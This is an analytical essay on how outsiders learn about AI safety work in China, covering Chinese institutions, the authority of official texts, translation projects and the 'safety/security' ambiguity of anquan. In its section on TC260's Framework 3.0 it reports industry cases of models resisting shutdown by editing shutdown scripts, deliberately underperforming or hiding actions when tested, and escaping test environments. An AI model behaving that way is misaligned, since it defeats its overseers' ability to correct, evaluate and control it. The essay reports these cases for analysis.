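# How outsiders track AI safety work in China, and what their sources miss

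## What do outside observers want to know, and what evidence can they use?

China and the United States build the world's most advanced AI systems, so people outside China have a practical interest in what Chinese institutions do about the dangers. Much of that interest concerns frontier AI risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable systems. This includes help with weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Almost nobody abroad can observe the Chinese work directly, such as by attending ministry meetings or watching a company test a model before release, and many of those most interested cannot read Chinese. Outsiders rely instead on official texts, translations, newsletters, think-tank studies, company disclosures, their own tests of Chinese models and occasional leaks.

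After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argued in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that leaders who know nothing about the other country's testing will assume that country has given up on safety to win a race. Sheehan also warned American officials against taking Chinese assurances at face value. In Sheehan's experience, long conversations help because they often reveal whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Such conversations give evidence of understanding, which may not lead to action, and very few people get to take part in them.

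### The institutions

The same names come up in nearly every source.

- The Politburo is the group of about two dozen leaders at the top of the Communist Party. Experts sometimes lecture to it at "collective study sessions", and the computer scientist Wen Gao has led one on AI.
- The State Council is China's cabinet. Observers search its yearly legislative plan for signs of a national AI law. The 2024 plan listed one as "under preparation", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by a Beijing social enterprise that follows the subject.
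- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet regulator and the authority that AI companies deal with most. A chatbot cannot open to the Chinese public without its approval.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the technology industry. In April 2026 it and nine other institutions ordered universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees.
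- The Ministry of Science and Technology has an expert committee on AI governance, which in 2021 issued ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control.
- TC260 is the national standards committee on cybersecurity, and it drafts AI safety standards and frameworks. In spring 2026 it launched a working group on AI, WG9, with 89 member organisations, among them the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Siemens. That count comes from SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026); SESEC is a European project that stations a standards expert in China.
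- CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a think tank under the industry ministry that also tests models.
- Shanghai AI Lab is a government-backed research institute and one of the country's most prolific publishers of technical safety research.
- CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions, launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) names the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao among its leading figures.
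- The main AI companies include the large firms Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent, and the younger developers DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI.

Some people hold posts in more than one of these bodies. Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Lab and chairs WG9. Wang Jingtao chairs TC260 and is a deputy director of CAC, as an agenda from SESEC (2026) shows. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the American think tank IAPS, describes CAICT's leading role in the industry alliance through which 17 companies announced safety commitments in December 2024. So when an outsider finds the same worry in a lab's paper, a draft standard and a company pledge, all three may come from the same group of people.

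### Four kinds of activity

AI safety activity means anything people in China do to reduce harm from AI, and it takes four forms. Statements are what leaders, officials, scientists and executives say or sign. Rules range from binding regulations down to voluntary standards, following the ordering in Ng's *AI Policy in China*. Research means technical papers on making AI systems safer. Company practice is what developers do in-house when they train, test and release a model. It is the hardest of the four to see and matters most to anyone worried about an accident.

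Different people produce each kind, often for different reasons, so evidence of one is weak evidence of another. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risk at a summit in Britain. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) pointed out that the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories. Beijing also had a diplomatic motive for signing, because it feared exclusion from international bodies that govern AI, so the signature alone doesn't show whether it was concerned about the risk.

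Research has also been ahead of regulation. In 2021, Wen Gao co-authored a paper on an AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people, and argued that without countermeasures the result would be catastrophic. Over the following year, CAC and its partners issued China's first two regulations aimed at AI, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. They required safety evaluations, but Sheehan explains that these were meant to stop politically sensitive content and content that infringed citizens' economic or social rights.

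Even one committee's treatment of AI risk can change within months. In February 2024 TC260 published a technical document on generative AI that advised providers to watch for "long-term risks" such as deception, self-replication and misuse for biological weapons. Ng notes that it contained no concrete tests for these risks. The first draft of the national standard based on it, in May, left them out. In September TC260 published a framework that discussed frontier AI risk at length, including loss of control. Someone who had read only one of the three documents would have formed a firm but incomplete opinion of how TC260 treats these risks.

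Rules do reach companies. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI systems had gone through the state's registration process, which gives regulators access to a model before release. Under the standard behind this process, developers should maintain a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on 31 risks and refresh it monthly. Violations of "core socialist values" head the list of risks, according to *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), an analysis by China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. Registration is therefore decent evidence that somebody checked a model's political answers, but little evidence that anybody checked whether it could help someone build a weapon. It is also uncertain whether developers comply with the rest of the standard. In an introductory note to *Cybersecurity Technology*, its translation of the final text, the Georgetown University think tank CSET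 doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter measures amid "cutthroat competition" between developers.

Research output is easier to count. Concordia AI found that Chinese institutions published about 18 frontier safety papers a month in 2024, up from seven a month in 2023. Universities wrote most of them, so the growth is good evidence about university laboratories but poor evidence about what Alibaba or DeepSeek does in the week before a release. In the same review, Concordia AI found companies' internal practices too opaque to describe, so it covered their pledges and their leaders' remarks instead. Many observers make the same substitution without saying so. A company that publishes nothing on safety may still test its models.

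### From an event to a claim in English

Information about AI safety in China goes through several steps before it appears in English. Someone has to record an event, and someone has to publish the record. A person abroad has to be able to access the record and notice it. Then someone translates it, someone interprets it, and others repeat the interpretation. Information can drop out at any step, and it can also change from translation onwards.

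For example, in spring 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report on the safety of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own by calling tools and running code. Earlier that year, an agent called OpenClaw had attracted a surge of attention, and Chinese cybersecurity authorities had issued several hurried warnings. Concordia AI's newsletter issue *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) covered the report in English.

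Much of what happens in a standards committee is never recorded. A finished report gives its drafters' conclusions but seldom describes their disagreements. There is an English account of a dispute over a related project, a mandatory standard for agents, because SESEC attended TC260's meetings in Zhuhai that spring. Some participants complained that the definition of an agent was still unclear, and some feared that binding rules would come too early and hold back innovation. The week's programme also included a closed-door seminar, for which SESEC gives only the title.

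TC260 might also have withheld the report or released it late. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) describes the standards body as less transparent than before, with delays of months before the full text of a new standard appears. China finalised two standards on AI training data and data labelling in April 2025, and by 19 December CSET had not found a public copy of either. Even published documents may be inaccessible from abroad, because some Chinese websites block visitors from certain countries, a practice called geo-blocking. Access to English accounts can also be restricted. Two of the English notices of TC260's 1 July 2026 guideline on deploying agents come from a members' association (USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*) and a subscription news service (MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents*, 2026).

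Someone then has to notice the relevant documents. TC260 has published more than 400 standards and is developing over 80 more, most of them on topics such as cryptography and identity checks. Concordia AI picked out the agent report because Concordia works on AI safety and had recently joined WG9. Its readers see what its staff choose to cover.

The agent report's ninety pages are a lot to translate for a small audience, though machine translation has made the work much easier. The newsletter Sinocism published a translation of a government policy on agents alongside the Chinese text, with the credit "Translated by Claude, edited by Sinocism.com". There may also be a legal obstacle. *工业具身智能安全标准化研究* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, March 2026), a TC260 technical report on AI-driven industrial robots, carries a notice that forbids translating any part of it without written permission from the committee's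 secretariat. If the agent report carried a similar notice, English readers would be left with summaries.

According to Concordia AI, the agent report identifies 11 security threats and proposes eight new standards, focusing mostly on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. It also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and mechanisms for intervening in a running system, which Concordia describes as "suggesting some concern about loss of human control". That inference is reasonable, since Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control in a Chinese standards roadmap the year before. But the inference isn't certain, because an engineer who wasn't worried about loss of control would also want a way to stop a program that is deleting the wrong files.

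Capable readers can disagree sharply about the same pledge. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the company commitments of December 2024 as a sign of "surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards. China Media Project called them a case of "imagined convergence", and pointed out that ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the standard that puts political content first. Singer based his reading on the pledge, while China Media Project based its reading on the standard. Each may be right about its own document, but neither reading establishes what the 17 companies do.

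Claims tend to lose their hedges as they are repeated. One careless retelling can turn "some concern" into a Chinese plan against rogue AI. Smaller details change too. Ng and Concordia AI both place the passage on long-term risks in the technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024, while IAPS mentions it only as part of an initial draft. Someone who read only IAPS could conclude that TC260 had cut the passage before publication. Accounts of the July 2026 guideline also differ. USITO describes it in a notice as supporting people who use agents, while MLex writes in a summary that it "requires" security assessments.

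### Selection effects and the word anquan

Outside observers face a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the events they hear about differ systematically from those they don't. For example, a reader who knows Chinese scientists' opinions only from the joint statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western researchers, will overestimate how worried Chinese scientists are in general. The people who sign are the ones worried enough to attend. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety, whereas Wen Gao described human-level AI as a distant possibility. One remedy is to look for material that wasn't prepared for foreigners. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* relies mostly on Chinese-language sources, many of them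 speeches to wholly Chinese audiences. This greatly weakens the suspicion that the scientists were performing for outsiders, but the sources still leave out scientists who never speak publicly about the subject.

The other difficulty is that the word anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese writers use it for the cybersecurity of a model, the control of political content and the prevention of catastrophe. Context often, but not always, shows which they mean. Concordia AI calls TC260's WG9 the "AI Safety Working Group", while SESEC calls it the working group on "AI Security". *Translation* (2019), from Stanford's DigiChina project, used "security" in a passage about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, where most English readers would expect "safety". The robot report by Zhou and colleagues itself translates four types of anquan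 into English as "safety", "security", "robustness" and "trustworthiness".

Any count of Chinese "AI safety" items depends on whether the person counting reads *anquan* as "safety" or "security". The agent report proposes eight standards on agent *anquan*, on subjects such as testing and the connections between agents. Depending on the reading, a person can count all eight as AI safety standards or file them under cybersecurity and count none.

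## Which official documents count, and for how much?

Chinese official texts differ in political authority, which depends on who issues them, and in legal force, which depends on the consequences of ignoring them. A text often has more of one than the other. A speech by Xi Jinping has as much political authority as any text, but no regulator can fine a company for disobeying it. A CAC regulation gets far less attention abroad but can keep a chatbot off the market. The list below runs roughly from most to least political authority.

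1. Leaders' speeches and Politburo readouts. A readout is an official summary of a meeting, which the Party publishes in place of a transcript. Neither form creates a legal duty, but people lower down cite both to justify their own projects. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, Xi called for systems for "technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response".
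2. Party and State Council plans. These give ministries a direction and sometimes a task, and companies feel nothing until a ministry acts. In 2024 the Third Plenum, a policy-setting meeting of the Party's Central Committee, promised oversight systems for AI safety. Government white papers have a similar standing. One on arms control, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* covered, described the risks where AI meets dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent".
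3. Laws. The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, and its Standing Committee pass these, and they can bind everyone. They don't always use that power. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a provision on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no new binding obligations for developers in it.
4. Departmental regulations. CAC issues most of those on AI, usually together with other ministries, and companies must obey them. The registration of chatbots rests on CAC's rules for generative AI.
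5. National standards. TC260 drafts them and the Standardization Administration of China releases them. Three standards on generative AI from April 2025 are only "recommended". But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) explains that providers must submit keyword libraries and test datasets when they register, so in practice the standards work as requirements.
6. Voluntary frameworks, practice guides and pledges. TC260 and industry bodies produce these, and nobody has a legal duty to follow them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* mentions a draft TC260 guide to using the agent OpenClaw safely, and commitments on agent safety that 13 companies signed.
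7. Reports by state think tanks. These commit nobody, including the ministry above the think tank, though the same institution may also help to write standards. CAICT's ranking of AI risks, discussed below, is an example.
8. Expert drafts. Scholars write these proposed laws on their own account. One would protect whistleblowers at AI companies.
9. State-media commentary. This commits nobody, and its weight depends on the outlet and the author. *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, published a commentary on AI cooperation with the United States in June 2026, which Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) reported. An essay in the Party journal *Qiushi* in April 2025 called for stronger assessment of technological risks, AI included. Its author was the minister of state security, so it belongs nearer the top of this list.

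Because officials reuse set phrases, outsiders compare each new text with earlier ones to find changes. The April 2025 session was the Politburo's first on AI since 2018. Concordia AI found that the readout contained the government's first use of "unprecedented risks and challenges" for AI, and that the three safety systems were more specific than anything from the 2018 session or the Third Plenum. Concordia took this as a strong signal of the leadership's attention, but the signal concerns AI in general. The readout does not mention generative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems about as capable as people at most tasks. The guest lecturer, Zheng Nanning, is a computer vision expert who has rarely discussed large models in public.

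### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi attended WAIC in person for the first time on 17 July 2026 and gave an address titled "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). Much of the address offered developing countries training places, cooperation centres and a weather-warning system. Safety came up in the second of his four main points, where he asked governments to keep AI "always under human control". He returned to it near the end, where the official English reads "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

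In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. In January he had raised the subject at a Politburo session about future technologies in general. Arcesati also pointed out that his richest earlier remarks on AI came from study sessions that outsiders could read only in summary, whereas this time they had the full text.

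Even with the full text, readers can disagree about what Xi meant. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, added 29 notes to the official translation, and the most useful ones concern "control". In the 2010s officials used "controllable" for a vague idea of the state's command over its own AI technology. In the early 2020s some documents began to use it explicitly for human control over AI, and officials now use it for industrial systems too. "Loss of control" varies just as much in meaning, and has referred to AI-powered industrial systems going wrong. Arcesati found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Xi's closing line is therefore not proof that he fears a rogue superintelligence.

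The phrase about human control is less ambiguous, but it is also older. Sheehan traces it to the ethical norms that the science ministry's expert committee issued in 2021. It appeared again in 2023 in the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's main diplomatic statement on the subject, which Xi personally approved. The phrase is good evidence that human control of AI is an aim of Chinese policy, but not that anything changed in 2026. Xi had not used the wording about loss of control before, but its meaning is uncertain.

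Sheehan also gives a more literal version of the closing line. In it, the faster AI advances, the more promptly measures against loss of control must improve. The official English dropped that link between the speed of the technology and the speed of the response. In another passage, the English has China laying "great emphasis on safety and security", whereas the Chinese formula gives equal weight to development and *anquan*. (Sheehan prints the Chinese, but his own English gloss loses "development" as well, apparently by a slip.)

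He expects people throughout the system to quote the speech in regulatory disputes and grant applications, because a link to Xi's words helps their case. Researchers who work on loss of control could benefit, whatever Xi intended.

### Three versions of a voluntary framework

TC260 was quick to use Xi's speech. On 14 September 2026 it published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), whose preface repeats his description of the new wave of AI almost word for word. One of the framework's five governing principles is to prevent loss of control. Under that principle, the framework warns about AI agents whose behaviour gets out of control, then reuses Xi's sentence about monitoring, early warning, emergency response and human control. So at least one body close to the regulator applies Xi's words to software that acts against people's wishes.

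The committee had been moving that way for two years. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already covered frontier AI risk at length, and the committee presented it as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) describes its more detailed classification of risks and its principles for grading them. Version 2.0 also warned that misuse of AI could have catastrophic results.

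Version 3.0 gives AI agents and robots their own risk categories and adds an appendix on managing agents. It is also much more concrete about frontier risk. In the preface, the drafters write that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, or speeding up its own development, and that people should watch whether this outruns their ability to foresee and control it. A boxed passage describes models that refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script. It also describes models that detected they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done, and others that broke out of their test environments into real outside systems.

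The drafters attribute these cases to industry reports and name no models. The passage shows that they follow such incidents closely, but not that anyone in China has reproduced them. They also call promoting innovation the first priority, and list foreign export controls on chips and software among the *anquan* risks. The document can therefore be quoted to support either the claim that TC260 fears rogue AI or the claim that it cares mainly about growth and supply chains.

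None of this is mandatory. Companies still have reason to care, according to Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, because regulators can measure them against the framework and customers will trust them more if they follow it. Wen was speaking to the state broadcaster CCTV, in an interview reprinted in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The regulator, CAC, guided the drafting and its data and technology centre took part, according to the official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as CAC's way of keeping its influence without rushing out new binding rules.

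Officials have begun to describe how checks might work. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state radio report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, another of the drafting bodies, described a combination of self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, of CAC's data and technology centre, admitted in the same report that China still lacks routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. His admission is better evidence of the present state of oversight than the framework's list of principles.

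Readers abroad can easily overestimate the framework's status. *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), an article in the English-language state newspaper China Daily, carries an editor's note that attributes the framework to "the Chinese government". A standards committee issued it, and a reader who relies on the note might mistake it for a government policy that companies have to obey.

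### The AI law that scholars wrote

China has no AI law, but there is similar confusion about one. In its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans, the State Council said a draft was being prepared for the NPC Standing Committee, which prompted two groups of legal scholars to write their own. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, led one group, whose Model Law reached version 3.0 in March 2025. It would require licences for high-risk uses of AI and make central government departments open channels for whistleblowers.

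The other group published its draft through Zhang and Yang, in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, which CSET translated. CSET's headnote calls it "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law" that has circulated among legal scholars. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the government had drafted it. The words "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars" in the full title prevent this mistake unless someone shortens the title. The risk is greater in a database. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* reproduces articles under which developers "shall" ensure safety and bear legal liability, and someone who finds one of those articles through a phrase search will see what looks like law.

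The Carnegie Endowment notes that China's leaders promised to create and improve AI laws and policies after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025. But in May the State Council's new plan no longer mentioned an AI law, only "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI". Zhang Linghan, the lead author of the scholars' draft, argued in the state press that the approach was evolving, not stalling, and that the government would first add AI provisions to other laws and pass small, targeted regulations, then work towards a comprehensive law. The Cybersecurity Law's new provision fits that account. But Zhang has a stake in the project, and the account is hard to refute because any delay is compatible with it.

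Late in 2025 Zhou published an essay urging a comprehensive law, and proposed a further measure to let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of dangerous AI. It is more accurate to report this as a senior scholar's recommendation than as "China weighs power to halt AI". Concordia AI reports that Zhou also conceded that China's lawyers have not agreed on whether they need such a law at all. In October 2026 Concordia AI (2026) was still reporting on new drafts by experts.

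The drafts are useful evidence of what well-connected scholars think can be said and would work. The yearly legislative plans and bills that reach the Standing Committee are better evidence of what the state intends.

### One think tank's ranking of loss of control

On 24 November 2025 CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety that includes a method for prioritizing risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. According to Concordia AI, the method makes loss of control over AGI a medium-to-low priority. CAICT rates its severity as very high, but its near-term likelihood and the maturity of the technology as low. It still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Leaks of personal or business data by chatbots in certain industries rank higher, at medium, because they are likely, though less harmful.

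A think tank under a Chinese ministry accepts that people might lose control of AI, rates the harm as very severe and wants the country to prepare, but it ranks loss of control below chatbot data leaks. An optimist could report only the first part of this finding and a pessimist only the last, and both would be accurate. The ranking combines how bad the outcome would be with how soon it could happen, and loss of control is rated low only on the second. A Chinese expert who held this view could move loss of control to the top of the list after one alarming year without changing their values.

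The CAICT report doesn't represent the government's position either. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, while CAC oversees chatbots and guides TC260's framework. Ten months after the report, the framework described shutdown resistance as something that had already happened. The two texts may differ because they came from different institutions or because they were written at different times.

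### Empty talk or early warning?

Sceptics think most of this language is worthless as evidence of how China will act. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicted that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, had argued similarly that China's AI rules gave the public little protection and mainly encouraged the industry to grow. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, reports that in September 2026 Xi said in Washington that AI must stay under human control, while China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". This seems to support the sceptics, but the two positions are compatible, since a government can want AI under control and still refuse to slow down. Xi called for cooperation on AI safety again in November, according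 to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), but this adds little evidence for either side.

Others use official language to predict policy. After the Shanghai speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicted in DigiChina's forum that regulation would tighten, most likely through more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* took a middle position, saying that officials had raised AI safety for discussion but "haven't made up their mind".

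The record so far is mixed. In the standard for generative AI, tests for political content survived from the draft to the final text, and companies now have to submit evidence of this testing when they register. The final text still omits the long-term risks that TC260 had left out of the first draft. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) had found frontier risks in plans for technical standards only weeks before the final text was published without them.

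Within five months, the Politburo's call for emergency response systems led to a TC260 practice guide on responding to AI security incidents. But the guide is voluntary, and Sheehan notes that China's first technical document on the subject dealt mostly with content, along with some data and cybersecurity problems. A reader of the Politburo's readout could have correctly predicted a new document but would have been wrong to expect preparations for a rogue model. The AI law appeared in the cabinet's plan two years in a row and then disappeared from it. The principle of human control has spread from a ministry's expert committee to Xi and then to TC260's framework, but after five years none of the texts stating it imposes an enforceable duty on developers.

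In these cases, the speaker's seniority did little to predict whether their wording would become a requirement. Wording became a requirement when it matched something CAC already wanted and could enforce through its existing registration procedure. Elsewhere, official language gave a fair idea of what the next document would cover but little idea of how binding it would be. These are a handful of well-known cases, and phrases that never became rules tend to go unnoticed, so official wording probably turns into rules less often than the cases suggest.

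The Chinese government seems to have the means to introduce the missing rules on frontier risk. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the government could use its existing tools to make developers publish safety policies, and that such policies would fit its stated goals. When the post appeared, no leading Chinese company had published one.

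## Who translates Chinese AI safety material, and what gets lost?

Most foreigners who follow Chinese AI policy read it in English, so they depend on the few people who translate it. Chinese official bodies publish some English translations. Academics, think tanks and newsletter writers produce many of the rest, and they translate what they think their readers want.

In 2019 Jeffrey Ding, then China lead at the Center for the Governance of AI, described a "language asymmetry" in AI news. Big Western stories, such as a report on malicious uses of AI or a breakthrough at OpenAI, reached Chinese readers with analysis within a day or two, because Chinese technology outlets competed hard to cover them. Ding clearly implied, without saying so, that not much Chinese writing on AI reached English readers.

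Ding thought that Western observers overestimated Chinese AI partly because they didn't know what technical work Chinese companies were doing. An essay in Chinese, based on interviews with Tencent insiders, reported that "pitifully few" of the company's engineers worked only on improving its algorithms, while English headlines described China's technology giants as outspending Silicon Valley. Ding also pointed to Chinese writing about AI risk. Zhou Zhihua, who runs a leading laboratory at Nanjing University, had argued that AI researchers should stay away from strong AI even if it is possible.

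Ding gave no count of articles in either direction. Many of his translations came from the outlets that covered Western AI fastest, so he was seeing that coverage at its best. But others had noticed the same gap. In 2018, *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy* announced a $250,000 grant from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative to DigiChina, because international discussions of China's AI policies "frequently take place in a vacuum".

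### How the projects choose their texts

Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, usually carries one translated article or report per issue, so a safety document can be passed over for something more entertaining that came out the same week. About three years after starting the newsletter, Ding told a McKinsey podcast that he chose pieces he had "really enjoyed reading that week". In some issues he previews ten recent articles, and readers vote for the next feature by email or in the comments, with extra weight for paying subscribers. Early in 2026 they voted overwhelmingly for a CAICT report, which became ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, although Ding had been hoping for an article called "The People who Resist AI". In mid-2026 the ten candidates in ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)* included CAICT's latest safety tests of AI agents, alongside articles on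 companion robots, the price of the chatbot Doubao and the rivalry between Zhipu and MiniMax.

CSET works more like a translation bureau, with an in-house team under Ben Murphy, who according to CSET spent 14 years at the CIA, partly as a linguist. The team translates whole government documents, including standards, and takes requests, but it can be slow. CSET took five weeks to translate TC260's technical document of February 2024, more than six months for the first draft of the national standard based on it, and almost 19 months for a draft standard on data labelling. When that last translation appeared, in October 2025, the finished standard was among those CSET could not find in public, so English readers had only the draft and could not tell what had changed.

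CSET also maintains Scout, a service of its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) that summarises Chinese articles on science and technology. ETO's *Documentation* lists 13 sources, among them CAICT, the science ministry's newspaper and several business and electronics sites. Neither CAC nor TC260 is on the list, though CSET's analysts can add items from their own reading. A language model drafts each summary, and two editors check it and leave out articles they find vague or redundant.

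ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) lists its editors' 29 favourites from 11 May to 21 July, which are mostly about chips, robots, energy and company finance. The only one that comes close to AI safety is a draft regulation from August 2025, almost a year earlier, that would require ethics reviews of AI that could endanger people or sway public opinion. ETO warns users not to infer Chinese priorities from Scout, and the warning applies here because the list reflects what the editors found interesting and is very weak evidence of how much safety work there was.

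The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, runs a translation archive called Interpret: China. Subject experts help CSIS select texts based on who wrote them, how widely others cite them, whether they give the official line or a new argument that might affect policy, and whether their authors meant them as a signal. CSIS also publishes specialists' commentaries on groups of translations. DigiChina, at Stanford University, translates and explains Chinese laws and plans on technology, and collects short comments from several experts when something important happens.

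China Law Translate, founded by Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center, covers laws and regulations. The China Project's *Why the law matters in China* describes it as a "Wiki-style resource", and The Wire China's *Jeremy Daum on How Beijing Is Controlling China's AI Industry* (2025) describes Daum as still contributing to it. The site is a sensible place to look for CAC's binding rules, but not for think-tank reports or scientists' speeches.

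ChinaTalk and Geopolitechs mainly publish analysis, and translate passages where they need them. ChinaTalk has a small staff under its founder, Jordan Schneider, according to the newsletter directory Reletter. Geopolitechs' *About Geotechnopolitics* describes the newsletter's only author as a former government lawyer who now works for a global technology company and holds non-resident posts at think tanks, including the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. Someone with that career can explain a regulator's aims better than most outsiders can, but may also have reasons to avoid offending regulators or the industry. The author presents everything in the newsletter as personal opinion.

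| Project | Host and funding | Latest sign of activity |
|---|---|---|
| ChinAI | Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University; voluntary subscriptions | Mid-2026 |
| DigiChina | Stanford University; mainly the Ford Foundation, according to DigiChina | July 2026 |
| CSET translations and Scout | Georgetown University | July 2026 |
| Interpret: China | CSIS; the Carnegie Corporation of New York | Translation concerning a Politburo session of 28 April 2026, on the site of CSIS |
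| China Law Translate | Jeremy Daum, with contributions from a community of translators | March 2025 |
| ChinaTalk | Independent publication | June 2026 |
| Geopolitechs | Personal project; free to read | Probably 2026; Reletter lists it as daily |

DigiChina has slowed down. In June 2026 the newest dated item on its home page was from December 2025, though its forum on Xi's Shanghai speech followed in July.

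### Faithful translations of a skewed selection

A 2026 study in the translation journal *Babel*, *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)*, compared 335 Chinese texts from CSIS's Interpret: China archive with their English versions. It found little systematic difference in meaning. The slant came from which texts CSIS chose and how it framed them, repeatedly presenting China as a security rival or a rising economic power. CSIS says it aims for "a more objective understanding of China", and the study argues that accurate translation isn't enough to achieve this. But showing how far the archive departs from what Chinese authors write would require comparing it with the texts CSIS passed over.

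What outsiders learn about Chinese views on AI safety can depend heavily on which texts are translated. On 2 April 2024 CSIS published *Chinese Assessments of AI*, in which Arcesati and Creemers commented on four newly translated texts: an academic article on ChatGPT and national security, a CAICT white paper on AI-generated content, remarks by a vice minister of science, and a readout of a State Council meeting on rural revitalisation. The commentators described Chinese concerns about undesirable content, American dominance, data leaks and unemployment. Creemers thought the four texts together sketched "the parameters of China's approach" to advanced technologies. Neither commentator mentioned AI systems that deceive people or copy themselves.

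Two days later CSET published its translation of TC260's technical document, which told companies to watch for those same risks. Nobody had mistranslated anything, but someone who read only the CSIS package that week would have concluded that Chinese officials weren't discussing frontier AI risk, while reading only the CSET translation would have led them to the opposite conclusion.

### What has changed since 2019

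Far more Chinese material now reaches English readers. CSIS set up *Interpret: China* in February 2022 with money from the Ford Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation, according to CSIS, and ETO launched Scout the following year. The Safe AI Forum, an American charity that promotes international cooperation on extreme AI risks, now runs a fortnightly briefing. Its *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin* says the briefing will cover government filings, standards, company releases and technical safety papers. In July 2026 the Australian think tank ASPI started a newsletter, *AI Under Heaven*, which concentrates on how China uses AI to pursue its national strategies. A technical paper on alignment is much more likely to appear in the Safe AI Forum's briefing than in ASPI's newsletter.

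Translation has also become faster. China's State Council issued its "AI+" plan on 28 August 2025. Twelve days later, *China's New AI Plan* (Irene Zhang, 2025) gave ChinaTalk's readers passages of the Chinese text beside English translations, in a layout made with the language model Claude. CSET's older translations of standards took months.

The asymmetry hasn't disappeared, however. The CAICT report that ChinAI's readers chose cites a German research centre's working paper on jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), an international list of vulnerabilities in language models, and Stanford University's annual AI Index. ChinAI described Chinese scholars and policymakers as "very plugged into" AI governance elsewhere, and Ding admitted learning about several developments from the report. Meanwhile, Ding translated only the first half of a set of slides summarising the report,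 planned to take notes on the second half a week later, and asked for volunteers to help with the full text.

This is one well-connected think tank, so it doesn't prove that Chinese officials in general read Western research. A proper test of Ding's claim would count how often government reports on each side cite the other side's work, and measure how long after publication they do so.

### Safety, security, or both

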